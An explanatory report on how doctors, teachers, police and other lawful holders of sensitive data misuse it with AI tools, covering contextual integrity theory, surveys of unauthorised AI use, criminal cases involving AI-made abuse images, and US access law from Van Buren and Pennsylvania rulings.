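# Misuse of AI by people who lawfully hold sensitive data about others

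## Why permission to hold data does not settle how it may be used

Doctors, schools and personnel departments lawfully hold sensitive information about other people, such as patient notes, photographs of pupils and staff files. They now handle much of this material with AI tools, including chatbots, image generators and software that searches and summarises documents. Misuse in this setting differs from hacking or theft because the person responsible had a right to hold the data. In a hypothetical case, a teacher uploads a class photograph to an AI image tool and asks for a newsletter page. Another teacher at the school uploads the same photograph and asks for a picture that will humiliate one of the pupils. Both teachers have the same right to hold the photograph, and because the file is identical, software that scans uploads for children's faces will flag both uploads or neither.

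The pupils here are third parties, meaning the people whom the data is about, who neither use the AI tool nor run it. Lawyers call them data subjects. (The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, uses "third party" differently. Its definition, reproduced by the EU's railway agency in ERA's *Third party*, excludes the data subject, the organisation in charge of the data, its contractors and the staff who handle the data under their authority.) Each teacher is an authorised user, someone whose job or contract entitles them to hold or open the data. The purpose is the reason the school collected the photograph or gave the teacher access to it, and every later use is judged against it. Article 5 of the GDPR, *Principles relating to processing of personal data* (2016), requires data to be collected for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes"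 and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them.

People who lawfully hold data can misuse it carelessly or deliberately. Careless disclosure means sending third-party data to an unapproved tool for legitimate work, as when a doctor pastes a patient's note into a personal chatbot account to finish a letter before the end of a shift. Deliberate abuse means using lawfully held data to harm, exploit or pry into the person it concerns. Security agencies often group the two together. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes a US government definition of insider threat that covers the misuse of authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", and notes that official guidance counts carelessness and mistakes alongside malice. That makes sense for an agency guarding secrets, since a leaked file is leaked either way. The patient has more reason to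 care about the difference, because having her note sit on a company's server is a different injury from having her own doctor use it against her.

### To open, to use, to pass on

When people say that someone "has access" to a file, they conflate permission to open the data, permission to use it for a given purpose, and permission to pass it to a given recipient. American health law, as published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, distinguishes these fairly well. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), the security rule for electronic records, defines access as the ability or means to read, write, modify or communicate data, and a user as a person or entity with authorised access. Neither definition mentions the purpose of access, which other provisions address. eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*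 separates "use", which includes sharing, examining or analysing information within the organisation that maintains it, from "disclosure", which includes releasing it to anyone outside.

The doctor with the personal chatbot account is allowed to open the note and use it to write the letter, but not to send it to the chatbot company. The teacher who wants to humiliate a pupil may be in the opposite position. If the school has approved the image tool, he is allowed to send class photographs to it, and only what he uses them for is wrong. Where the AI model runs also matters. If a hospital runs one on its own servers, a doctor's query stays inside the organisation and counts as a use. The same query to an outside company's chatbot is a disclosure, even though the two may look identical on screen.

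According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Third Party (Article 4(10) GDPR)*, employees who receive data in their official capacity are recipients under the GDPR, not third parties, but they become third parties if they step outside that capacity or abuse their access. An employee's legal status can therefore change even while they keep the same job and the same access to the data.

### Contextual integrity

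Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the best-known account of why the same information may properly go to one person and not to another. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) tied privacy to the norms of particular social settings, so information that is appropriate to share in a clinic may not be appropriate to share in an office. The idea was already familiar in practice, and Nissenbaum (2007) cited the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as concrete examples.

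In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting, not on whether the information stays secret. "Flow" is her neutral word for the passing of information from one party to another, which schools and hospitals need in order to work. A full description of a flow specifies five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information travels, such as consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion or sale. A description that omits a parameter is ambiguous, and she cites two large survey studies, built on short invented scenarios, as evidence that people fill the gap in different ways.

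Suppose a family doctor sends a note about a patient's chest pains to a cardiologist who will treat her. The subject is the patient, the sender is her doctor, the recipient is a treating specialist, the information is her symptoms and medication, and the transmission principle is that the note is shared in confidence for her care. A patient would expect all of this. If the doctor pastes the same note into a public chatbot to shorten it, the subject, sender and type of information stay the same, but the recipient is now a technology company and the transmission principle is whatever that company's terms of service allow.

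American law also distinguishes between these recipients. Under the eCFR definitions, a clinician who receives a record to treat the patient is not a "business associate" of the hospital, but a company that processes records on the hospital's behalf is. The hospital may let such a company receive electronic records only after obtaining satisfactory assurances, in a written contract or similar arrangement, that the company will safeguard them. In Nissenbaum's terms, the contract changes the transmission principle and can make an improper flow proper, even though the note is unchanged.

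AI researchers have based tests of language models on this scheme. In a typical item from *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic health condition, and Jordan has given permission to share this. The person asking is in turn a consulting specialist, a relative, an employer, a stranger and a journalist. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) uses just two criteria, treating sharing as appropriate only if the context calls for the information and the recipient has a legitimate role.

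However, the scheme can fail to detect misuse by authorised users. Suppose the hospital has signed its contract, and two doctors send the same note to the same approved chatbot. One wants a discharge letter. The other is in a boundary dispute with the patient and wants something to embarrass her with. The sender (a treating doctor), recipient, subject, type of information and contractual terms are the same for both requests. Nissenbaum reports that Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped to formalise the theory, has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, since US health and financial privacy rules mention it so often. She writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". Her own worry is company takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data it could never have obtained by asking for a transfer, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale when a doctor reuses a note for a private quarrel.

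The patient spoke to the quarrelling doctor in confidence, for the sake of her care, and he broke that condition. One could cite this in defence of the original five, but the condition belonged to an earlier flow, from patient to doctor. Nothing in the later flow, from doctor to chatbot, reveals the breach, so anyone who designs a safeguard has to ask about purpose separately.

Nissenbaum also explains why purpose should matter so much. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, change doctors repeatedly or avoid care, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning may support reporting an infectious disease to public health officials over the patient's objection, so a use of data is not misuse simply because the person the data describes objects to it.

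Diamantis grants in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that contextual integrity has become a dominant academic theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, and then collects criticisms of it. James Rule, for instance, doubts that conscientious analysts who apply it to the same facts would reach the same answer. Diamantis adds that in court such looseness would favour the side with more money and better lawyers, usually the company. The looseness is worst with new technology, because analysts must then compare it to an older setting. Pasting a patient's note into a chatbot looks routine if the chatbot resembles a dictation machine, but like a breach if it resembles a stranger on the telephone. This is a real weakness when the question is whether staff may use a new tool at all. It hardly matters when a teacher sets out to humiliate a pupil, because no analyst would defend that, and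 the difficulty is detecting it. The five parameters plus use still work well enough as a list of things to find out.

### What AI changes

People misused records and photographs long before AI. AI has reduced the skill and time this takes. Making a convincing fake photograph used to require practice with editing software, but now a person can make one by giving an image model a sentence or two of instruction.

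Inference has become easier in the same way. Nissenbaum describes a "data food chain" in which analysts derive more revealing facts from less revealing ones. For example, the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from their purchases, and people's positions in a Facebook network revealed their sexual orientation. Such projects required specialists and large datasets, but a manager can now give a chatbot a team's absence records and ask who is probably pregnant. The guess may do harm whether or not it is right. Common sense suggests that the norms protecting news of a pregnancy should also cover the shopping list or absence record used to infer it, but Nissenbaum writes that companies tend to assume that whoever lawfully holds the raw data may infer what they like from it. Removing names from the text is a weak defence. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose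 LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) cites repeated demonstrations that an adversary can reconstruct sensitive facts from the clues that remain.

AI also makes files much faster to search. Reading several thousand files for gossip about one person would once have taken weeks, which offered some protection. AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps on their own, can do it in one request. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) also points out that nobody knows beforehand which documents an agent will touch. An officer who asks an agent for everything about an address may get back details of people she had no reason to look up and whose files she never chose to open.

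Ganesh and colleagues also explain why safeguards have not kept up. Developers used to build a system for one job and could fit its privacy protections to that job. Now a single chatbot corrects grammar for one person and discusses a diagnosis with the next. Of the 31 research papers on protecting prompts that they read closely, more than three quarters proposed a method meant for every use, and all 11 publicly available tools they found were for general chatbot use. These methods are designed to protect the user from the company that runs the model or from someone who intercepts the message. A tool that strips names from prompts may well help the hurried doctor with her letter, but it does nothing about a user who is himself the threat. Tests centred on other people's data are recent. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which measures how well models protect people other than the user, notes that earlier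 work such as the PrivacyLens benchmark included cases with several data subjects but did not separate them from the rest.

### Who can act, and what each can see

Responsibility and evidence are both spread across several parties. The most important records are access logs and prompt logs. An access log lists who opened which record, when, and what they did with it. A prompt log records what a user sent to an AI tool and what came back. The provider, the company that runs the AI model, may have no prompt log if the customer has zero data retention. Under that arrangement, the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after answering, except in stated cases.

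| Who | What they can observe | What they usually cannot observe | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own reason, the file, the request and the result | What the provider does with the data afterwards | Stop, choose an approved tool, own up to a mistake |
| Employer | Access logs, duties and caseloads; prompt logs where the tool runs on the employer's account | Prompts from a personal account or phone | Restrict access, question staff, discipline them |
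| Provider | The prompt, the uploaded file, the answer and, if it keeps them, earlier conversations | Whether the user's stated job is real, how the user knows the third party, what the employer permits | Refuse, warn, close the account, report |
| Third party | In the EU, when and why someone consulted their data, if they ask | Prompts and, as a rule, the names of the staff who looked | Complain, sue |
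| Regulator or court | Logs and testimony that it can demand after a complaint | Anything that nobody recorded | Order changes, impose penalties |

The law requires some of this visibility. Under the US security rule, healthcare organisations must record activity in their systems, review the logs regularly and sanction staff who break the rules. A business associate must also tell the hospital about any security incident it becomes aware of, so an employer can learn about incidents from its provider. That duty depends on a contract, though, and no such contract exists when staff use AI tools for work without their employer's approval (shadow AI).

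How much third parties can find out about the use of their data depends heavily on where they live. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-579/21* (2023), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, concerns an employee and customer of the bank Pankki S who learned that colleagues had looked at his data several times in late 2013. The Court held that everyone has a right to know when and why their data was consulted. According to a summary by the legal news site Mondaq, people cannot demand the names of employees who acted on the employer's instructions unless they need them to exercise their rights effectively. An employee who snoops is not acting on instructions, so the limit as summarised does not clearly cover the case in which a name would matter most.

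The provider may see a request without knowing the user's caseload, while the employer knows the caseload but often never sees the request. When proper and improper uses start from the same input, other signals are needed to tell them apart. For the class photograph, these could include the instruction typed with it, the image produced, whether the teacher works with that pupil, how many more photographs of the same child follow, and where the image goes next. The provider might catch the instruction and the image, but only the school knows whether the teacher works with the pupil. If a fake image circulates in the class, the pupil may well see it before the provider or the school does.

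## Telling mistakes, curiosity and deliberate abuse apart

The two teachers with the class photograph are invented, so the reader knows which of them means harm. To work this out in a real case, an investigator needs to know what the person held, why they held it, where their entitlement ended and which system they used. How anyone found out has little bearing on guilt, but it matters to people designing safeguards because it shows who was in a position to notice.

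Some cases fall between careless disclosure and outright exploitation. Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's AI assistant to summarise her neighbour's file because she is curious about his illness. She knows she is prying, so her act belongs with deliberate abuse. It still needs separate treatment because she may do nothing with what she learns, and because her request resembles the routine summaries the assistant writes for nurses all day.

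One way to distinguish this nurse from the doctor who pastes a note into her personal chatbot account is to ask whether each would still have done wrong if the employer had approved both tools for patient data. The nurse would, but the doctor would not, because her only fault was using an unapproved tool to finish a letter about her own patient. Concealment is a much less reliable test. People who use forbidden software for honest work also hide it from their managers, and anyone accused of abuse has good reason to plead carelessness.

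### Surveys of careless disclosure

Careless disclosure rarely ends in a criminal court, so the evidence about how common it is comes mostly from surveys. In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells AI tools to the healthcare industry, surveyed 518 healthcare professionals about AI tools their organisations had not authorised. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 17% had used one and about 40% had encountered them at work. The 57% appears to add the two groups together, and it is a poor guide to how many people use such tools because several people may have noticed the same colleague using one.

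Half of the respondents gave faster work as the reason for using unauthorised tools. Clinicians cited curiosity more often than administrators did, presumably about the software rather than a patient. Ignorance of the rules does not look like the whole explanation. Administrators were three times as likely as clinicians to help develop AI policy (30% against 9%) and somewhat more likely to know it well, yet 19% of them admitted to using an unauthorised tool, against 15% of doctors. The four-point gap could easily be chance in a sample of this size, but administrators were clearly not much more likely to follow the rules.

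None of these figures measures disclosures. The finding that one respondent in ten had used an unauthorised tool for direct patient care comes closer, but a doctor who asks a chatbot about the usual dose of a drug could answer yes without having revealed anything about anyone. The sponsor also has an interest in the result, because its report advises managers to find "enterprise-level tools" that do the same jobs safely, and the sponsor sells tools to that market. This is no reason to reject the numbers, and the advice may well be right, but a disinterested researcher would probably have asked what people typed.

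Black Book, a market research firm, did ask about this in a survey of 136 front-line staff. Within a month, 58% had used generic AI tools, and 17% of those users sometimes or often included identifiable data. The 17% in the Wolters Kluwer survey is a different measure, because it is a share of everyone questioned. Black Book's percentages work out to about 79 users, of whom about 13 included identifiable data. That is roughly a tenth of the sample, and even if the firm had picked its respondents at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 16%. Some of those 13 people may have broken no rule, since their employer may have approved the tool and signed a suitable contract with the company behind it.

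A Swedish survey of 357 physicians began in December 2023, two years before Wolters Kluwer ran its survey. The three surveys can't reliably be read as a trend, because they sampled different kinds of staff as well as different years.

### Curiosity

Curiosity is harder to document than carelessness because a person who looks at a file out of curiosity may leave only an ordinary entry in an access log. When the Pankki S customer learned that colleagues had opened his file, he could not have told from that alone whether they were curious or doing their jobs.

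Curiosity is hard to identify reliably. A police officer who looks up a photograph of a woman he met on duty may be checking her identity, indulging an idle interest or collecting material to abuse later, and the log entry is the same in each case. Some of what employers classify as curiosity will therefore be abuse at an early stage, or abuse they could not prove. AI tools may make the distinction a little easier where the employer keeps prompt logs. If a nurse asks an assistant whether her neighbour has ever had treatment for alcoholism, the prompt indicates her reason far more clearly than a record that she opened his file.

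None of the convictions described below is for curiosity alone. An employer can warn or dismiss a snooping nurse without leaving a public record.

### Stephen Kamnik and the police database

In November 2024, state police officials in Pennsylvania noticed that the computer of Corporal Stephen Kamnik, a trooper since 2011, was using an unusual amount of internet bandwidth. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. State Police corporal pleads guilty to making thousands of deepfake porn*, which draws on the affidavit for his arrest, evidence on the computer showed that he had been connecting an external hard drive to it. The drive held thousands of pornographic images, including about 3,000 deepfakes of real people that he had made with AI.

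Some of the source photographs came from the state's driver's licence database, and others were mug shots and pictures from a law enforcement database. The state held these to license drivers and to help the police identify people. Kamnik had access to them as a police officer, but he had no police reason to open them. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Pa. State Police Cpl. Pleads Guilty to Using Work Computer* states that he obtained hundreds of photographs of women through JNET, a secured database, in violation of its usage policies. He therefore exceeded his entitlement as soon as he opened a record for himself, before he used any AI. Making pornography from the photographs was a further and much worse wrong.

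The offender made some of the material at the barracks, on state-owned devices. He had also secretly filmed colleagues, a district judge and women he met on duty, including some involved in domestic violence investigations. A single prosecution can therefore involve both data the offender could lawfully access and data he stole or recorded secretly, so it is better to classify each act separately than to classify the person.

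The alert that exposed him was about network traffic, not whose photographs he had opened. A colleague who downloaded films all day might have set off the same alert. He had been misusing state computers for years by then, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, and the evidence of his JNET searches came from his phone and a hard drive at his home. The published accounts do not mention any review of his lookups before the bandwidth alert. If he had used his own internet connection for everything except the lookups, his employer would have had no such traffic to notice.

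Kamnik pleaded guilty to 15 charges in April 2026. WPXI's *Pennsylvania state police corporal sentenced for sex crimes, including secretly recording coworkers* (2026) reported on 2 November that he would serve five to ten years in prison, followed by seven years of probation, and must register as a sex offender for life. The Inquirer had reported in April that the plea would require him to register for 15 years.

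### William Haslach and photographs taken at school

William Haslach worked in two Minnesota school districts between 2021 and January 2025 as a lunch monitor, traffic guard, paraprofessional (a classroom assistant) and summer programme assistant, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former School District Employee Pleads Guilty to Using AI Technology*. He took ordinary photographs of children while looking after them, then used AI to turn the photographs into sexual abuse images. He admitted to creating more than 690 of these images, depicting at least 91 children, and to covertly taking an indecent photograph of one child. Prosecutors had found no evidence that he shared the images he created.

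State prosecutors charged him in January 2025, and a federal indictment followed, according to FOX 9's *Ex-school district employee used AI to create child sexual abuse images*. He pleaded guilty in late April 2026. *Ex-Minnesota school employee sentenced for AI child sexual abuse images* (Wermus, 2026) and KFIL Radio's *Former Minnesota School Worker Gets 15 Years for AI Child Porn* both report a sentence of 15 years in federal prison. Both reports are dated 7 December 2026, but the hearing may have been on a different day.

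The limit of Haslach's entitlement is less clear than that of Kamnik's. The Justice Department does not say whether the districts let lunch monitors photograph pupils. If they did, Haslach overstepped when he altered the ordinary pictures, and if they did not, he overstepped when he took them. Either way, his job gave him the company of children and their parents' trust, and he made the files himself, so an access log would have contained nothing about the photographs when he took them. Tighter control of police databases might have stopped Kamnik. Similar controls in a school office would have made no difference to Haslach, though a rule about personal phones and cameras might have helped.

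Carl Innmon, a fifth-grade teacher in Austin, Texas, also used pictures from school. In 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 200 months in prison for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Austin ISD Elementary Teacher Sentenced to 16 years in Federal Prison* (2026) reports more than 365,000 files on a laptop and an external drive. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Former Texas teacher gets 16 years in prison* (2026), some were AI-generated from real images of pupils in a classroom, and investigators identified two children from the school where he worked. Innmon had also been a substitute teacher at about 20 other schools in the district. The AI images were only part of a very large collection, so the misuse of pupils' pictures was less central to his CSAM possession case than to Haslach's case.

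### David Tatum and the missing professions

In May 2023, a jury convicted David Tatum, a child psychiatrist in Charlotte, North Carolina, of producing, transporting and possessing child pornography. He received a 40-year prison sentence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Charlotte Child Psychiatrist Is Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* says he used AI to make sexual images from ordinary photographs of minors, including two from a school dance and a first day of school. Fox News reported that he used pictures of former girlfriends, which would mean they came from his private life rather than his practice. Neither account links an AI image to a patient, so his case may not be an example of a clinician misusing patient data.

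WSOC-TV's *Former child psychiatrist sentenced for sexually exploiting children by using AI* reported that investigators had identified six victims, none of them Tatum's patients. But *United States v. David Tatum* (Rushing, 2025), the appeal court's opinion upholding his conviction and sentence, refers to two covert videos of a patient. The trial judge found that Tatum believed the patient was a minor. The patient had in fact turned 18 five days before the recording, which may be why investigators did not include the patient among the six victims.

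Tatum used a camera to abuse his position as a doctor, but he misused AI on photographs from elsewhere. His case will often appear in lists of clinicians who misused AI, but it belongs there only because he was a clinician. It is not evidence that patient records or clinical photographs reached an AI tool. The jury did raise a question about purpose that would apply to other cases. Jurors asked whether they could consider his motivation or should view one of the recordings "in a vacuum", and the appeal court approved the trial judge's answer that they could consider motive.

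| Convicted person | What he held and why | Where the entitlement ended | System used | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamnik, police corporal | Licence and police photographs, available to him for police work | When he opened them for personal reasons | Work computer, external drive, online AI tools | Employer noticed high bandwidth use |
| Haslach, school employee | Photographs he took of children in his care | At the alteration, or earlier if he had no permission to take them | His own computers and devices | Justice Department does not say |
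| Innmon, teacher | Pictures of pupils in a classroom | At the alteration, at the latest | Laptop and external drive | Justice Department does not say |
| Tatum, psychiatrist | School-event photographs, with no known link to his practice | Outside his professional entitlement altogether | Online AI application | Someone who knew him reported suspicions |

Photographers are harder to find among decided cases. In 2024 federal prosecutors in Texas charged a school janitor who also photographed school sports and cheerleading events, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but an indictment is only an accusation. A youth ski coach in Minnesota was sentenced to 78 months in prison for making abuse images from photographs of children he coached. The headline and opening summary of the Department's *Ski Coach Sentenced to 78 Months Imprisonment* do not mention AI, so he may have used ordinary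 editing software.

None of the convictions here involve personnel staff, or clinicians who misused a patient's record with AI, but that doesn't show that these groups behave better. Misuse that produces sexual images of children is more likely to lead to a conviction, because the images are illegal to possess and police forces have specialists who look for them. If a manager asks a chatbot which of her staff is probably pregnant, the answer is legal to possess. If anyone finds out, she is more likely to face an employment claim than a criminal investigation.

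### How the school cases came to light

We know how three school cases from 2025 and 2026 were discovered. In North Carolina, police arrested a teacher in February 2026 after Google reported material in a cloud storage account. Vernon (2026), in *Former Vandalia Christian School teacher used AI to create explicit images*, summarises a detective's testimony that Google sent seven reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The first report reached the local sheriff through the FBI and a state agency. According to the detective, searches of the man's home and school then revealed that many of the images depicted pupils, with their faces added using AI or photo editing software. The teacher has been accused but not convicted.

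Pupils reported the other two cases. A middle school teacher in Illinois faces charges after student reports and a police investigation, according to the OECD's *Libertyville Teacher Used AI to Create Child Sex Abuse Images of Students*, although that title states the accusation as fact. The OECD's summary is labelled as AI-written, so it is weaker evidence than a court document. In Georgia, a student's report started the case against a vendor who stocked drink machines in schools, according to WSB-TV's *Student report led to man's child sexual exploitation case* (2026). He is a boundary case because he had a reason to be in the building but was not a member of staff. Croft (2026), in *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors*, reported that he was sentenced to 40 years in September 2026, after a conviction on 118 counts involving more than 150 victims.

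| Route of discovery | School cases, 2025 and 2026 | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by a cloud storage company | North Carolina teacher | Accused |
| Reports by pupils | Illinois teacher | Accused |
| | Georgia vendor | Convicted |
| Report by a colleague | None | |
| Discovery by the employer | None | |
| Official announcement does not say | Haslach and Innmon | Convicted |

With only three known routes, the empty rows are weak evidence, and either of the two cases in the bottom row could fill one of them. The OECD's *Gold Coast Teacher Charged for Creating AI-Generated Child Exploitation Images* reports that an Australian teacher accused of similar offences had used a work-issued laptop and that the school dismissed him. His employer's monitoring might have caught that, but the summary does not identify who found the material. Cardozo (2026), in *Exmaestro de escuela secundaria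 recibe 5 años de prisión tras declararse culpable*, reports that another teacher, formerly at Corinth Middle School, received five years in prison in May 2026 after pleading guilty in a case of AI-generated pornography.

Still, the known routes to discovery have strikingly little to do with controls on AI. Google reported files in storage, and Kamnik's employer noticed bandwidth use. Pupils reported two of the others, and an acquaintance reported Tatum. Published accounts do not attribute any of these five discoveries to an alert from the AI tool that made the images or a check on who had opened which record. A company that scans stored files can recognise an illegal image, but it took searches in North Carolina to connect the images with the man's pupils. Pupils may know both who is in a picture and who had the chance to take it, but they can only report what they have seen or heard about.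 If a man keeps everything on a drive at home, as Kamnik kept some of his material, they have little to go on.

### Why nobody can state a rate

A headteacher or hospital director will want to know what share of staff abuse data in this way. Convictions cannot supply the answer. Let N be the number of people with lawful access, r the share of them who commit abuse, d the chance that somebody discovers it, and p the chance that a discovery ends in a public conviction. The number of convictions, C, is then roughly

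C = N × r × d × p.

Solving for r means dividing C by N × d × p, but d is unknown because undiscovered abuse is missing from the records, so r is very uncertain. In a hypothetical profession of one million people with ten convictions in a year, there would be 20 abusers, or one in 50,000, if half of all abusers were convicted. If only one abuser in 200 were convicted, there would be 2,000, or one in 500.

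The value of p also varies with the kind of abuse. The Justice Department credits the Haslach, Innmon and Tatum prosecutions to Project Safe Childhood, a national programme against the sexual exploitation of children that dates from 2006. None of these cases involves a comparable programme against people who look up a former partner's medical history. Public cases will therefore over-represent sexual images of children, even if prying is far more common. Someone who designed a safeguard from news reports alone would focus on images and neglect text.

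It is also hard to decide which convictions to count. The Justice Department's announcement about Innmon does not mention AI, so a researcher who searched official announcements for the term would miss his case. In the North Carolina case, the detective referred to "AI or photo editing tools" without specifying which. Delay also distorts the count. Haslach was first charged in January 2025, and news of his sentence came almost two years later, so convictions in 2026 partly reflect how people used the tools available in 2024.

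It is also unclear what unit a rate of misuse should use. Haslach was one employee, but his case involved at least 91 children and over 690 images, so a rate per employee would make his conduct look much rarer than a rate per child. Criminal counts are an even worse unit, because they can fall when the conduct has not changed. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Pa. State Police Corporal Faces New Charges Regarding Secret Recordings* (2025) lists 608 counts against Kamnik, 517 of them for unlawful duplication. A year later he pleaded guilty to 15 charges, which the Attorney General described as covering "the full scope of conduct" in the charging documents.

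Surveys do have a known denominator, the number of people who answered, but their numerator is unreliable. Staff may readily admit to using an unapproved chatbot to save time, but few will tell a market research firm that they looked up a neighbour, let alone that they made sexual images of a pupil. The figures for unapproved tools are not even an upper limit on abuse, because people can also misuse data with approved tools. Statistics about organisations that have already had an incident do not help either. Wolters Kluwer's report cites an IBM study in which 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident had lacked proper access controls, but that figure excludes organisations without an incident, including any with equally poor controls.

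To estimate the rate of misuse, an employer would have to randomly sample all uses, including those that raised no alarm, and find out the purpose of each. The sample would still miss photographs like Haslach's if they never passed through the employer's systems.

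## Deciding whether a particular use is allowed

To count the misuse in a sample, a reviewer first has to judge each use. Separate rules govern opening a file, using it for a new purpose, sending it elsewhere and making something from it, so no single law settles whether a use is allowed. A reviewer can work through these rules with five questions.

| Question | What a failure means | Would a corrected request be acceptable? |
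|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the user entitled to open the data? | Misuse from the start | No |
| 2. Does this use serve the purpose? | Misuse, even with an approved tool | No |
| 3. Is all of the data needed? | Too much data for a proper task | Yes, without the surplus |
| 4. May this recipient have it? | A proper task in the wrong tool | Yes, in an approved tool |
| 5. Is the output itself forbidden? | Misuse, however proper the rest | No |

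Asking the questions in this order saves work. A reviewer can often settle the question of entitlement by checking an access log and a staff rota. If a nurse had no reason to open her neighbour's file, the reviewer need not ask how many pages she sent to the AI assistant. The output is the exception to this order, because a sexual image of a pupil is criminal however its maker got the photograph, and a reviewer who finds one can stop there. The hurried doctor with the personal chatbot account sent data to a recipient that was not allowed, and perhaps sent too much of it.

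### Van Buren and the entitlement to open a file

In *Nathan Van Buren v. United States* (Barrett, 2021), the US Supreme Court split over what entitlement means. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and complained to the local sheriff's office. The FBI then set up a sting in which Albo offered Van Buren around $5,000 to look up the licence plate of a woman he said he had met at a strip club, supposedly to check that she was not an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, although he had learned in training that personal use of the database was improper. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

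The Act punishes anyone who obtains information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Exceeding authorised access means using it to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Both sides agreed that Van Buren could log in and look up licence plates, but they disagreed about the word "so". The government took it to cover the circumstances of the search. On that reading, an employee might lawfully open a folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting, and commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help with a job application to a competitor. Van Buren argued that "so" referred only to the method the definition had just described, using a computer that one may access. On his reading, an employee exceeds authorised access only if he takes a file from a folder that is closed to him, whatever his motive.

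Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, agreed with Van Buren. She described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, and the same is true of each area within it. The 1984 version of the Act had mentioned the purpose of the access, but Congress later removed those words. The government's reading would also have made criminals of millions of people who read the news on a work computer against their employer's policy.

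One of her arguments concerns the difference between accessing data and using it. A police department might forbid officers to use the database for private purposes, which limits access, or forbid them to use information from the database for private purposes, which limits use. The department might see little difference between the two rules, but on the government's reading, the same lookup would be a federal crime under the first rule but not the second.

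Justice Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that a person is "entitled" to something only if the proper grounds exist, much as a valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Van Buren had no proper grounds for his search. Barrett replied that this argument gave the word "so" no limiting effect. The dissent's reading is closer to ordinary speech, and Barrett nearly conceded this when she wrote that her opponents "might have a point" if the Act had not defined its own phrase. Her reading is stronger because the Act did define it.

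The search was still improper. Barrett wrote that it "plainly flouted" department policy, so Van Buren fails the purpose step of the five-step test. Congress can also punish people for obtaining data for a bad purpose. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994, for example, forbids people to obtain personal information, including photographs, from motor vehicle records for any use outside a fixed list of permitted ones.

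### Why Pennsylvania law reaches further

Kamnik, the state police corporal who made deepfakes from official photographs, also had access to the database he searched, the state's secured JNET police system. He still pleaded guilty in April 2026 to four felony counts of unlawful use of a computer, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General. His searches would probably not have been a crime under the federal Act after Van Buren.

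A state appeal court had explained the difference three years earlier, in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Eric Bradley Derr* (McLaughlin, 2023). Prosecutors alleged that Derr, a police officer in Williamsport, had run 93 illegitimate JNET checks on 28 women between 2015 and 2019. The women included a colleague, another colleague's wife and a woman he had met during a drug arrest. The trial judge doubted that legislators meant to make Christmas shopping on a work computer at lunchtime a felony, and dismissed the computer charges based on *Van Buren*.

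The appeal court reversed this decision. The Pennsylvania statute punishes a person who "exceeds authorization to access" a computer, but it does not contain the phrase "entitled so to obtain", on which the federal decision had depended. It also defines access broadly, to include retrieving data from a system or otherwise using it. Because the statute has no special definition of exceeding authorisation, the judges consulted dictionaries and concluded that it meant going beyond the limit of official permission. JNET's user agreements confined officers to official purposes, so Derr's permission "stopped where official police work ended". The court ruled only that the charges could go to trial and did not decide whether Derr was guilty.

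The two courts could reach opposite results because they were interpreting different statutes. The US Supreme Court is the final authority on federal law, but Pennsylvania's courts decide what Pennsylvania's statutes mean. Barrett based her decision on the text of the federal Act, not on any constitutional limit, so it does not prevent a state from making purpose matter. The worry about lunchtime shopping remains, however. Prosecutors in Derr's case answered that courts would dismiss such trivial charges, but that leaves ordinary employees relying on the good sense of prosecutors and judges. The appeal court declined to consider the point because it found the wording clear.

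Van Buren also left open what counts as a gate. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that Barrett did not decide whether only technical barriers count. According to a commentary on the legal site Lawfare, one of her footnotes hints that the test might rest on authentication, such as a password. This could matter to someone like Douglas Litwhiler, a former Pennsylvania police officer. In June 2026 a judge sent him for trial on 21 felony counts of unlawful use of a computer, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2026) alleges that he used JNET to stalk his ex-wife after losing his police job. If his old login still worked, a federal court would have to decide whether losing the job closed the gate or whether only cancelling the login would have. The same doubt affects an employer whose AI assistant can search every staff file for anyone who asks,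 because a written rule against prying may not count as a gate.

### Britain's consent test

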